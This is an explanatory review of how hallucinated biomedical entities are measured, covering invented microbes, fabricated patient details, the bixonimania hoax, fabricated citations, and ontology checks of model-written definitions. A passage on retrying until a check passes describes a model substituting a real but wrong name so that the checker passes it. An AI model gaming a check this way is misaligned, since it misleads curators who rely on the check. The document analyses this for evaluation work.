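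Wrong identifiers sometimes belong to something real, as a test in medical coding found. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (2026), versions of GPT-5 assigned procedure codes to reports of brain tumour operations. For every 100 reports, the models produced 18.8 codes that didn't exist and 15.6 that existed but meant something else. A check against the official list would therefore have missed about 45% of the hallucinated codes. The number of hallucinations also depended heavily on the set-up, ranging from 105 in one version to two in another.

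Evaluators can catch a mismatched identifier by retrieving its record and comparing the record's label with the name in the answer. Developers can also prevent these errors by having the model copy identifiers from a database instead of generating them, as Manda recommends for ontology work. The Entity Error Rate, explained in the next section, applies to the names in generated definitions.

### Two hundred invented microbes

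Testing whether a model accepts invented names is simpler, because the tester already knows which names are false. The largest such test for microbes is by Münch and colleagues (*Genome Biology*, July 2026). They made up 200 names, 50 of each type in the table.

| Type of name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Invented Latin genus and species | Solispira lumina |
| Real genus with an invented species | Mycobacterium ferrum |
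| Invented genus with a real species name | Temporibacter coli |

Münch and colleagues asked the model to rate how much is known about the species as "Limited", "Moderate" or "Extensive", or to answer "NA" if the name was not a real or recognised species or if there was no information about it. They counted any rating other than "NA" as a hallucination.

The test covered 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 and produced 11,399 outcomes. The models correctly answered "NA" in 7,526 cases (66%) and accepted the invented name in 3,835 (33.6%). The remaining 38 were technical failures. The acceptance rate ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, which accepted a single name, to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a small model from Meta. The larger gpt-5 rejected 97.5% of the names, and xAI's grok-4 rejected 96%.

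The 33.6% is an average over the models that Münch and colleagues chose, many of them small or old, so it doesn't estimate how often a current chatbot accepts a fake microbe. It also averages over easy and hard names. "Amber Field" doesn't look like a species, whereas "Mycobacterium ferrum" starts with the genus that causes tuberculosis. If the models had rejected all the English word pairs like "Amber Field", they would have had to accept about 45% of the other 150 names to average 33.6%.

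The wording of the prompt greatly affected at least one weak model. Münch and colleagues tried three prompts of increasing length, and only the two longer ones told the model to answer "NA" for an unrecognised species. Llama-3-8b-instruct accepted 98% of the invented names with the shortest prompt and 74% with the longest. For larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate fell from 1.5% to 0%. The results for all 57 models come from the longest prompt. People who ask a chatbot about a microbe usually don't add that it may not exist, so the acceptance rate in ordinary use could be higher.

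On the other hand, a rating is weaker evidence of hallucination than a description. A model that answers "Limited" for "Solispira lumina" has treated the name as real, but it has not made up a habitat or a cell shape. A cautious model might choose "Limited" for any name it doesn't recognise, on the assumption that somebody has described the species. Asking the same models to describe the 200 microbes would show how many of the models also invent facts about them.

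### Why a model that always answers "unknown" would score perfectly

All 200 names are invented, so "NA" is always the correct answer. A program that answered "NA" to every question would have an acceptance rate of 0% and beat all 57 models, although it would be useless to a microbiologist. Reports of the acceptance rate should therefore also give the share of real species that the model recognises. One simple way to combine the two measures is to average the share of invented names rejected and the share of real names recognised. A program that always answered "NA" would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%, as would a program that accepted every name, with the two scores reversed.

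Münch and colleagues also had 22 of the models rate real species. For these, gpt-5-nano and gpt-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the other models did. So gpt-5-nano's near-perfect score on invented names partly reflects a general tendency to answer "NA". It may still be better than the others at telling real names from false ones, but the acceptance rate alone can't show that.

Answering "NA" for a real species isn't always a mistake. The prompt allows "NA" when there is no information, and some real species are very obscure. A Google search for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* gave four results, compared with 118 million for *Escherichia coli*. A fairer control would use real species that are documented well enough that a model could have learned about them.

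Münch and colleagues also used the Google counts to check the ratings. If a model rates its own knowledge accurately, its ratings should be higher for species that appear more often on the web. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the ratings and the counts put the species in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.704 for gpt-4 but only 0.362 for gpt-4o-mini, mainly because gpt-4o-mini rated its knowledge as "Extensive" for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for gpt-4.

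The calculation left out species for which a model answered "NA", so each model's correlation covers a different set of species. gpt-4 answered "NA" for more of the species it didn't recognise, and Münch and colleagues suggest that this accounts for part of its high correlation. Web counts are also a rough measure of what a model could have learned, especially for a renamed species, whose results are split between two names.

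The models all gave the same rating of their own knowledge for only 91 of the 3,884 species. For 456 species, the ratings covered the full scale, with at least one model answering "NA" and another "Extensive".

The ratings still helped somewhat to predict errors. In a separate task, the models had to state traits of each species, such as its shape or whether it can move, and could not answer "NA". Average accuracy, corrected for how common each answer was, rose from 72.6% for species rated "Limited" to 76.2% for "Moderate" and 79.7% for "Extensive". When Münch and colleagues took the best model for each trait and kept only the species it rated "Extensive", accuracy rose from 69.5% to 98.1% for Gram staining, a standard way to classify bacteria, but fell by seven points for tolerance of extreme environments.

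They then used this filter to fill gaps in the trait data. To check the results, they had an AI agent search the literature for a sample of 45 new entries. It reached a clear verdict on 26, and the literature supported 21 of those (81%). That rate is high enough to suggest entries to a curator but too low to add them without review.

### Invented details in a patient's case

In the microbe test, the invented name is prominent and the question comes close to asking whether it is real. In medical use, a false name is more likely to appear among many true details, in a question about something else. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition, and had physicians validate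 them. One of the invented terms, according to HealthDay, was "renal stormblood rebound echo". The output counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the false detail.

Six models each received the cases under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs. The first condition used the default settings, the second added a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and the third set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero.

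The models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of outputs. Omar and colleagues describe this as the range across models and prompting methods, but it must exclude the cautionary prompt, which reduced GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. That prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which suggests that random sampling does not cause these errors.

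These rates are much higher than most of the large models' rates on invented microbes, but the tasks differ. In the microbe test, the question was about the name itself, and the models could answer "NA". In a patient case, the model has to interrupt its task to dispute something the user has presented as fact. It may also be reasonable for the model to accept a test result that a clinician reports. A model that interprets "serum" levels of an unknown substance has still failed, but it may have done so because it deferred to the user as much as because it lacked knowledge. Omar and colleagues' test can't separate these causes, though asking the model afterwards whether the detail exists would help.

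It isn't clear that newer models do better. Respan, a software vendor, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases on the same protocol in a 2026 follow-up, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. This second-hand figure needs confirmation. Another 2026 study by the same group planted several kinds of misinformation, including false recommendations in hospital discharge notes and health myths from social media. According to ConsultantLive, models accepted it in 50,108 of 158,000 prompts, or 31.7%. Much of the misinformation was false claims about real things, so this figure doesn't show that models have become better at rejecting invented names.

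*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions in May and June 2026. Of these questions, 45 contained something invented, such as a bracket system or a skull measurement. The invented item was the subject of the question in 20 cases and a detail in a realistic clinical question in the other 25.

A program marked an answer as a hallucination if it was at least 500 characters long and contained none of a list of hedging phrases. The program flagged 98 answers for describing a nonexistent appliance as if it were real. The 45 questions produced 225 answers, so the models accepted something invented in at least 44% of them. The true rate is probably higher, because some questions were not about appliances.

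The marking rule is easy to apply and consistent, but crude. A single hedge anywhere in an answer exempts it, even if the hedge is about something else. A long and blunt denial that the appliance exists could count as acceptance if the list doesn't include its wording. Reading a sample of both groups would show how often these errors occur.

The models also tended to make the most serious errors on the same questions. For answers that could change a patient's treatment, the question's influence on the outcome measured 0.83 on a scale where 1 means the question entirely determined it. This is partly because the rules can flag only certain questions for this kind of error. But if the pattern holds more widely, the choice of invented names could affect a test's result more than the choice of model.

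### Bixonimania

Models can also pick up invented names from the web. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg made up an eye disease called bixonimania and posted articles about it online. One was the preprint *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), whose four named authors (Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep) are also fictitious. It describes the disease as a pink discoloration of the eyelids that affects about one person in 90,000 and may result from blue light. It also reports a program that detects the disease with 92% accuracy.

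A careful reader would have noticed that the preprint was a hoax. The results section describes the accuracy as impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The listed funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation", and the acknowledgements include thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise.

Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. According to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some answers named the disease even though the question described only symptoms. The team had posted its first article only in March, which was probably too late for the models' training data, so the chatbots more likely found the claims through web search.

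These answers don't fit neatly into either of the two failures, because the chatbots didn't invent the name and, in the symptom questions, the user didn't supply it. If the chatbots found the preprint by searching, their answers were faithful to a source but false. The hoax also provides no error rate, because the published accounts quote individual answers without saying how many the team collected.

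Testers can't confirm that something exists just by finding its name on the web. Bixonimania, for example, has a preprint with its own identifier and now has an encyclopedia article describing the hoax. A curated disease ontology is a safer reference because someone has to approve each entry.

People with medical training can also miss a fictitious disease. *Retraction* (2026), a notice in the journal *Cureus*, withdrew a paper by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra on dark skin around the eyes. The paper had cited the bixonimania preprint, and the notice attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The authors disagree with the retraction.

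After *Nature* reported the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers about bixonimania. The same could happen with any published list of invented names. Münch and colleagues have released their 200 invented microbe names, so future models may learn that these names are false without getting better at spotting others. Testers therefore need to make up new names for each round of testing.

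### Invented references

References are easier to look up than most entities because they come with a title, authors, a year and often an identifier. Allaf and Ozcan describe a typical procedure. Their program looked up DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles, in the DOI registry CrossRef, and PubMed numbers in PubMed. If a reference had no identifier, the program searched PubMed for the first author, the year and the first six words of the title, and then for the title alone.

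The program either finds the reference, completes the search without finding it, or fails to complete the search because of a technical error. A completed search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the reference was fabricated, because these databases don't reliably cover books, clinical guidelines, preprints and some journals. Allaf and Ozcan therefore call references that a completed search doesn't find "non-retrievable".

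When the researchers counted every unverified reference as a hallucination, 449 of the 500 answers contained a hallucination of some kind. When they counted only references for which the search had finished and found nothing, the number fell to 371. The other 78 answers were apparently included in the first count only because a database request had failed.

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in March 2026 for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. They switched off web search and told the models not to make anything up. Two experts then checked each reference by hand against four sources and graded it, with the following results.

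| Model | References with any error | Entirely fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |
| All three | 55% | 28.3% |

The second column gives the rate of fabricated entities, since the "any error" column also includes real papers cited with a wrong page number. The prompt required exactly ten references, so a model that could produce only six real ones could not stop there without breaking the instruction.

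Errors also came in clusters. Grok-4 gave ten correct references on raised pressure in the skull but fabricated nine of ten on brain monitoring. The 300 references therefore provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would. When Seifi and Seyfi accounted for this clustering, the difference in fabrication between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 was no longer statistically significant, though both fabricated significantly more than DeepSeek-V3.

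A missing identifier was a warning sign, since the models gave none for 54.1% of the fabricated references, compared with 14.1% of the fully accurate ones. Of the 39 fabricated references with an identifier, 36 had one that was broken or belonged to a different paper. Seifi and Seyfi recorded the other three as resolving correctly, which by their definition means that the title and authors matched. A paper that doesn't exist can't match anything, so these three may be coding errors or partial matches. A reader who only checked that the link worked could still have accepted them.

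Aljamaan (2024) proposed an earlier measure, the Reference Hallucination Score, which combines errors in six bibliographic details with whether the reference is relevant to the question. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had the worst score, 11, while Elicit and SciSpace, which search for real papers, scored 1. Google's Bard produced no references. Irrelevance was the most common fault, affecting 61.6% of the 500 references, but an irrelevant reference can still be real. The score is mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed and a combined score doesn't show how many papers were invented.

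Some published papers contain invented references. In a study published in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University audited about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found that one in 277 papers from 2026 had at least one reference to a nonexistent paper (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

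| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

News reports describe a twelvefold increase, but these figures amount to a sixfold increase by 2025 and a tenfold increase by early 2026. The twelvefold figure may refer to the rate per reference instead of per paper.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. More than a quarter of the references Seifi and Seyfi examined were fabricated. The two rates aren't comparable because the audit counts only fabrications that remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them, and it includes papers whose authors never asked a model for a reference. The audit therefore can't measure how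 often models fabricate references. It also can't prove that a model produced any particular one, although models probably caused most of the increase, given its timing.

The audit may also have missed some fabricated references. The papers contained 126 million references, and about 29 million of them were not checked. If many of these lacked an identifier, the audit left out the kind of reference that is more likely to be fabricated, according to Seifi and Seyfi's results. Topaz and colleagues also used AI to separate fabrications from differences in formatting, such as shortened titles, and errors at that stage could have made the count too high or too low.

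Hosseini objects that the count treats all fabricated references alike, whether they support a paper's main argument or a passing remark. In comments reproduced in infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026), Hosseini considers inaccurate or biased citations a "bigger and more important problem". These include citations of real papers that don't support the claim, which looking up the reference alone can't detect.

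## Checking generated definitions against an ontology

A definition is harder to check than a single name because it mentions several entities and states how they relate. In *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026) count many terms that still had no definition in 2025, both in the Disease Ontology, which catalogues human diseases, and in Uberon, which covers animal anatomy. Each yearly release fills only a small part of the gap. A language model can help curators by drafting the missing definitions, but someone then has to check their quality. The usual shortcut is to compute how similar each draft is to a definition a curator wrote.

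### Why text-similarity scores miss a wrong name

The Uberon definition of the pterygoid process, a projection on the underside of the skull, begins "the process projecting downward from either side of the sphenoid bone". The zebrafish database ZFIN reproduces this definition in *sphenoid bone pterygoid process*. If a model wrote "pterygoid bone" instead of "sphenoid bone", the definition would be false but would differ in only one of those eleven words.

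ROUGE-1 is a score based on shared words. If $U(S)$ is the collection of words in the model's text and $U(R)$ the collection in the reference text, then, in the form that *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives,

$$P = \frac{|U(S)\cap U(R)|}{|U(S)|}, \qquad R = \frac{|U(S)\cap U(R)|}{|U(R)|}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For the false definition, $P$ and $R$ are both 10/11, so the score is 0.91. A correct paraphrase, "a bony projection that extends down on each side of the sphenoid", shares only four words with the reference and scores 0.35. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gives the same scores here. BLEU counts short runs of words that two texts share. With runs of one and two words, the false definition scores about 0.85 and the correct paraphrase about 0.30.

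*BERTScore* (2019) introduced a score that doesn't need exact matches. A neural network converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context, and each word is worth its similarity to the closest word in the other text:

$$P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\cos(x_i, y_j).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the embeddings of the $n$ words in the model's text, the $y_j$ are those of the words in the reference, and $\cos$ is their similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings. Recall swaps the roles of the two texts, and the final score combines precision and recall as ROUGE-1 does. This score penalises paraphrases less than ROUGE-1, but it still barely penalises naming the wrong bone. If the ten unchanged words matched perfectly and "pterygoid" had a made-up similarity of 0.8 to its closest match, the false definition would score 10.8/11,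 or 0.98. A high similarity is plausible because words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, and the names of two neighbouring skull bones occur in very similar contexts.

The underlying problem is that all these scores average over words, so the name of the bone counts about as much as "from".

Experiments on medical text show the same weakness. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) altered reports on spine scans and measured the effect on BERTScore. Naming the wrong vertebral level lowered the score by 5.3%, while paraphrasing lowered it by 6.6% and superficial structural changes by 11.5%. Some of their categories are debatable. Their example of a harmless paraphrase replaces "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion", which radiologists usually treat as different findings, and one of their harmful changes replaces "stenosis" with "narrowing", which means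 nearly the same thing. The result for vertebral levels is less open to dispute, since the wrong level is always an error.

In the same study, MAIRA-2, a model built for chest X-rays, began its report on a lower-back scan by describing clear lungs. Its average BERTScore on the dataset containing that scan was 89.7, compared with 91.6 for the best model.

In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote conclusions for meta-analyses from the correct source material and from negated versions of it. For four of the six models, the false conclusions got a slightly higher BERTScore than the correct ones. *CTest-Metric* (2026) describes a similar test on CT reports, where multiple factual errors lowered BERTScore by only about 0.02 but lowered F1-RadGraph, which compares the entities and relations in two reports, by 0.40. *ReEvalMed* (2025) reports that BLEU is more sensitive to real errors than BERTScore but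 also penalizes harmless changes of style.

Combining scores doesn't obviously help. *REBEAL* (2026), a benchmark for translation metrics, tests whether corrupted text can be detected from the gap between a metric that uses a reference translation and one that doesn't. This method scored at least 0.85 for copied or unrelated sentences but 0.52 for swapped entities, where 0.5 is guessing. However, a translation model with the same underlying network discounted the swapped entities almost entirely, so developers could probably train a metric to do the same.

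### From a definition to relations a program can check

Feng and colleagues instead check the relations in a definition against the ontology. A model receives a term's name and the names and definitions of its parents (the broader classes it belongs to), then writes a definition. An extractor, another copy of the model with different instructions, lists the relations in that definition as pairs of a predicate and an object, such as "part of, sphenoid bone". Each pair is a triple without its subject, which is always the term itself.

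Next, a program tries to ground every pair by looking for the predicate among the ontology's relations and the object among its entities, with help from an online look-up service for ontology terms. Because the extractor writes only names, it can't produce a valid-looking identifier that belongs to something else. A definition passes this existence check if it yields at least one pair and the program can ground every pair.

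Definitions that pass go to a reasoner, a program that works out the logical consequences of an ontology's statements. "Part of, lung" in the definition of a pulmonary alveolus becomes the rule that every pulmonary alveolus is part of some lung, which doesn't imply that every lung has alveoli. Feng and colleagues delete the term's old entry so that old and new statements can't mix, add the new rules, and use the reasoner to check for terms that have become unsatisfiable, meaning that nothing could belong to them without a contradiction.

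A reasoner can find a contradiction only if the ontology forbids something. *Uberon, an integrative multi-species anatomy ontology* (Mungall, Torniai and colleagues, 2012) reports that an early release contained 410 statements that two classes are disjoint, so that nothing can belong to both, and 751 spatial prohibitions, such as that the brain and the spinal cord share no parts. Another 216 rules restricted structures to certain groups of animals. If someone filed the fruit fly's tibia, a segment of its leg, under the vertebrate tibia, the reasoner would find a contradiction, because the vertebrate tibia is a bone, only vertebrates have bones, and the fruit fly is not a vertebrate. Matching names would not reveal this mistake, because both structures are called a tibia.

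### Entity Error Rate and Logical Inconsistency Rate

Each check has its own score. The Entity Error Rate (EER) is the share of definitions that fail the existence check:

$$\mathrm{EER} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\{\mathrm{ExistencePass}(A_i)=0\},$$

where $N$ is the number of definitions, $A_i$ is the set of pairs from definition $i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The Logical Inconsistency Rate (LIR) covers only the definitions that passed:

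$$\mathrm{LIR} = \frac{|C\cap U|}{|C|},$$

where $C$ is the set of terms whose definitions passed, $U$ is the set of new terms that the reasoner finds unsatisfiable, and the bars give the number of terms in a set.

Here is a made-up batch of five definitions.

| Term | Pairs from its definition | Existence check | Logic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary alveolus | part of: lung | Pass | Pass |
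| Pterygoid process | part of: pterygoid bone | Pass | Pass |
| Corticospinal tract | part of: brain; part of: spinal cord | Pass | Fail |
| Pupil | part of: eye; adjacent to: iridal hinge | Fail | Not run |
| Left kidney | none that the program can read | Fail | Not run |

Two of the five definitions fail the existence check, so the EER is 40%. One of the remaining three is contradictory, so the LIR is 33%.

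The definition of the pterygoid process is wrong but passes both checks. It passes the existence check because the pterygoid bone is a real Uberon entry, as ZFIN's *pterygoid bone* shows. It passes the reasoner's check because the example assumes that no rule forbids the link.

The opposite problem occurs with the corticospinal tract, which can correctly be defined as a bundle of nerve fibres that runs from the brain into the spinal cord. The extractor recorded the tract as "part of" the brain and "part of" the spinal cord, which produced a contradiction. It should have used "overlaps", the relation for structures that lie partly in each. Mungall and colleagues mention axon tracts as structures that may overlap the brain and spinal cord.

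The definition of the pupil fails because it mentions an "iridal hinge", a name invented for this table, even though its other pair is correct. One bad pair fails the whole definition, so detailed definitions are more likely to fail. If each pair had an independent 90% chance of being groundable, a definition with one pair would pass 90% of the time and one with five pairs only 59%. A look-up may also fail only because the ontology lacks an entry for a real term.

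### Results for diseases and anatomy

Feng and colleagues imitated the work of a curator who updates an ontology. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on the December 2023 release and tested them on terms that were new or newly defined in the 2024 and 2025 releases. As a stress test, they also held back 973 Uberon terms that are subject to strong logical constraints. Both models are fairly small open models from 2024, so the error rates don't indicate how a leading model of late 2026 would do.

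When a definition failed the existence check, the model received a diagnosis of the failure and tried again, up to five times. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B before and after these retries.

| Test set | Version | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases 2024 (188 terms) | Untuned | 0.222 → 0.236 | 0.608 → 0.619 | 67.0% → 37.8% |
| Diseases 2024 | Fine-tuned | 0.579 → 0.579 | 0.731 → 0.731 | 1.6% → 0% |
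| Anatomy 2025 (112 terms) | Untuned | 0.346 → 0.335 | 0.659 → 0.645 | 42.0% → 2.7% |
| Anatomy 2025 | Fine-tuned | 0.366 → 0.367 | 0.670 → 0.670 | 8.0% → 0.9% |
| Anatomy stress test (973 terms) | Untuned | 0.246 → 0.247 | 0.602 → 0.602 | 52.3% → 2.5% |
| Anatomy stress test | Fine-tuned | 0.379 → 0.373 | 0.674 → 0.669 | 40.3% → 2.4% |

In the first row, the retries reduced the number of failing definitions from 126 to 71 but barely changed ROUGE-L and BERTScore, so the text scores alone would not have shown this improvement.

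Text scores and EER sometimes improve together, however. Fine-tuning on disease definitions more than doubled ROUGE-L and nearly eliminated entity errors, so choosing the model with the better ROUGE-L would also have selected the one with fewer of them. The link was weaker for anatomy. On the 2024 anatomy terms, fine-tuning raised Llama's ROUGE-L from 0.332 to 0.421, while its EER rose from 17.7% to 21.9%. That increase is four definitions out of 96 and could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that the higher ROUGE-L would suggest.

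Logical contradictions were rare. The disease terms produced none, but this means little because only 26 of the 11,454 active terms in the 2023 Disease Ontology had strong constraints to violate. No run on the new anatomy terms produced more than two contradictions; fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, for example, had 2/96 in 2024 and 2/111 in 2025. The stress test produced somewhat more, both before and after a separate logic-repair step.

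| Model | LIR before logic repair | LIR after logic repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untuned | 4/949 | 3/949 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 28/950 | 4/950 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 12/951 | 2/951 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 11/914 | 10/914 |

The logic repair achieved the drop from 28 to 4 by having the model revise only the extracted pairs, leaving the text of the definitions unchanged. This is the right remedy when the text is correct but the extraction is wrong, as with the corticospinal tract. If the text is false, the repair removes the contradiction from the formal record but leaves the false sentence for people to read.

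The LIR can also be too low, because the reasoner may miss contradictions. Feng and colleagues wanted to use HermiT, but it couldn't finish even with 400 GB of memory, so they used ELK, a lighter and less complete reasoner that may miss contradictions HermiT would have found. Contradictions already in the ontology can make the LIR too high. *Towards semantic interoperability* describes a merged set of biomedical ontologies in which a single faulty statement made 599 classes unsatisfiable. Feng and colleagues ignore old terms that were already broken, but a new term can still inherit a contradiction from a broken parent, which would then be wrongly attributed to the new term's definition.

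### How much of the error comes from the extractor

The fall from 67.0% to 1.6% may not be due only to fine-tuning on the definitions, because Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the extractor. Definitions from the untuned model went through an untuned extractor that had seen only five examples. They used F1 to compare the extracted pairs with the relations that curators had recorded for the same terms. F1 combines precision (the share of extracted pairs that match) and recall (the share of recorded relations that the extractor found). On the 2024 diseases, Qwen2.5-14B's pair F1 was 0.127 untuned and 0.717 fine-tuned.

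So a good part of the 67.0% may be reasonable definitions that the extractor processed incorrectly. The F1 doesn't show how much, because Feng and colleagues measured it on generated definitions, and a bad definition also lowers it. It would help to run the untuned model's definitions through the fine-tuned extractor, and to run the curators' own definitions through each extractor. Any EER above zero on the curators' definitions would come from the extractor or from gaps in the ontology, since no model wrote them.

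The low figure after fine-tuning needs the same care. The fine-tuned extractor was trained on the ontology's own relations, so it saw many examples of names that exist. Its precision on the 2024 diseases was 0.630, so 37% of its pairs did not match anything the curators had recorded for the term, yet 98.4% of the definitions passed the existence check. Some of the unmatched pairs may be true but unrecorded, and others may be the fault of the extractor, but we would expect this gap if many errors consist of real names in the wrong place.

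Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B also had more contradictions in the stress test than the untuned version (28 versus 4), although its definitions were closer to the curators'. This could be another effect of the extractor. The number of extracted pairs per recorded relation (recall divided by precision) was about 0.56 for the untuned extractor on this test and 0.85 for the fine-tuned one. Extracting more pairs per definition creates more opportunities for a contradiction, so a higher LIR doesn't necessarily mean worse text.

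Grounding can also introduce errors. ZFIN's entry describes the pterygoid bone as corresponding to the inner plate of the pterygoid process, but its synonyms include "lateral pterygoid plate", which is the outer plate. A program that relied on this synonym would match a correct mention of the outer plate to the wrong entity and count it as a pass.

### Retrying until the check passes

The workflow makes up to six attempts at each definition and accepts the first that passes. Retrying would therefore lower the EER even without feedback. In the stress test, 52.3% of untuned Qwen2.5-14B's definitions failed on the first attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, $0.523^6$, or 2.0%, would still fail after six, compared with the 2.5% observed.

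That doesn't prove the feedback was useless, because attempts at the same term aren't independent. For the 2024 diseases, the same calculation predicts that 9% would still fail, but 37.8% did, so the model evidently kept failing on the same terms. A run with retries but no diagnosis would show how much the diagnosis contributes.

The retries also favour any definition that passes the check, whether or not it is accurate. A model told that the program can't ground "iridal hinge" can recall the right structure, if it has that information. It can also substitute a neighbouring structure that exists, use a broader name, or omit the relation, because one groundable pair is enough to pass. All of these lower the EER equally, but only the first improves the definition. Feng and colleagues compared the pairs with the curators' relations before the retries. Repeating that comparison afterwards would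 show whether the repaired definitions became more accurate or only easier to ground. Ratings by human curators, covered in a later section, would be better still.

For a curator, the existence check is still useful as a filter. A draft with names that the ontology doesn't contain needs work before anyone can enter it, whatever the reason they're missing. But passing the check is only weak evidence that a definition is true, because the EER could be 0% even if every definition named the wrong bone.

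### Comparing entities with the right answer

A checker can detect a swap between real entities if it knows which entities belong in the answer. In *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) propose a score that works this way, Mol-Hallu, for models that answer questions about molecules. They count an entity as a hallucination if it doesn't exist, or if it exists but isn't true of the molecule.

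The list used to find entities in a text contains 97,219 chemical terms, which a language model picked out of two chemical databases and people then reviewed. About half the terms describe molecular structure, and the rest are mostly properties, uses and natural sources. An entity in the model's answer gets full credit if it is in the reference answer. Otherwise it gets credit to the extent that its words appear among the entities in the database's description of the molecule, so a true detail missing from the reference answer isn't automatically an error.

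Let $\bar P_e$ be the resulting precision for entities and $\bar P_\varnothing$ the precision for all other words. Mol-Hallu combines them with a weight $\gamma$ that depends on how many entities are wrong:

$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{total}}}}, \qquad P = \gamma\,\bar P_\varnothing + (1-\gamma)\,\bar P_e, \qquad \text{Mol-Hallu} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$R$ is recall, which measures how much of the reference answer the model's text covers. Suppose one of an answer's four entities is wrong, $\bar P_e$ is 0.75, and $\bar P_\varnothing$ and $R$ are both 0.9. Then $\gamma$ is 0.5, $P$ is 0.825 and the score is 0.86. If all four entities were wrong, $\gamma$ would be 0, so only the entity precision would count, and the score would be close to zero however well the other words matched.

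When an answer has no wrong entities, $\gamma$ is 1 and the precision depends entirely on the other words. Two answers with perfect entities can therefore get different scores because one is phrased more like the reference. This may partly explain why reasoning models scored so low. DeepSeek-R1 scored 46.65 out of 100, compared with 62.16 for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of parameters. DeepSeek-R1 also had much lower BLEU and ROUGE scores, so some of the gap could be due to style.

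Li and colleagues' main demonstration of Mol-Hallu compares scores for texts with increasing numbers of factual errors. They report that Mol-Hallu penalises the errors exponentially, whereas BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, another score based on matching words, fail to reflect them reasonably. This confirms that the formula works as intended. But because the formula is built around the count of wrong entities, the score was bound to fall as errors accumulated, so the test doesn't show that the penalty is the right size. Agreement with chemists' ratings would be stronger evidence.

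The scores for real models are less consistent. MolT5-base had slightly higher text scores than MolT5-small but a much lower Mol-Hallu score, 44.74 against 59.01. MolT5-large scored 60.13, and it is hard to see why only the middle size should hallucinate so much more. Someone should rerun MolT5-base before relying on its score as an example of an error that text scores miss.

A separate experiment by Li and colleagues suggests where some of the errors come from. Many questions in the dataset give both the drug's name and its structure in text notation. Hiding the name or replacing it with a misleading one lowered accuracy by about 21%, while removing the structure lowered it by only about 5%. The models were mostly recalling facts associated with the name. A new molecule has no familiar name, so they would have few facts to recall about it.

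Mol-Hallu would flag "pterygoid bone" because that name isn't in the reference definition. If a term has never had a definition, a curator has no reference and can't compute Mol-Hallu, but can still run Feng and colleagues' two checks, which need only the rest of the ontology.

Matching entities also leaves most of the relation unchecked. If the reference answer is that the body converts codeine into morphine, and a model writes that the body converts morphine into codeine, both drugs still earn full credit because they appear in the reference answer.

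## Checking stated relations against databases and literature

To catch an answer that reverses the relation between codeine and morphine, a checker has to look up the relation itself in a database or in published papers.

### One triple, step by step

Suppose a model writes that the fungus *Cephalosporium acremonium* produces cephalosporin C, an antibiotic compound. The check takes five steps.

1. Ground both entities. The name of the fungus is out of date. *Accelerating Antibiotic Discovery with Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* lists four names for it, published between 1882 and 2011, and *Sarocladium strictum* is the latest.
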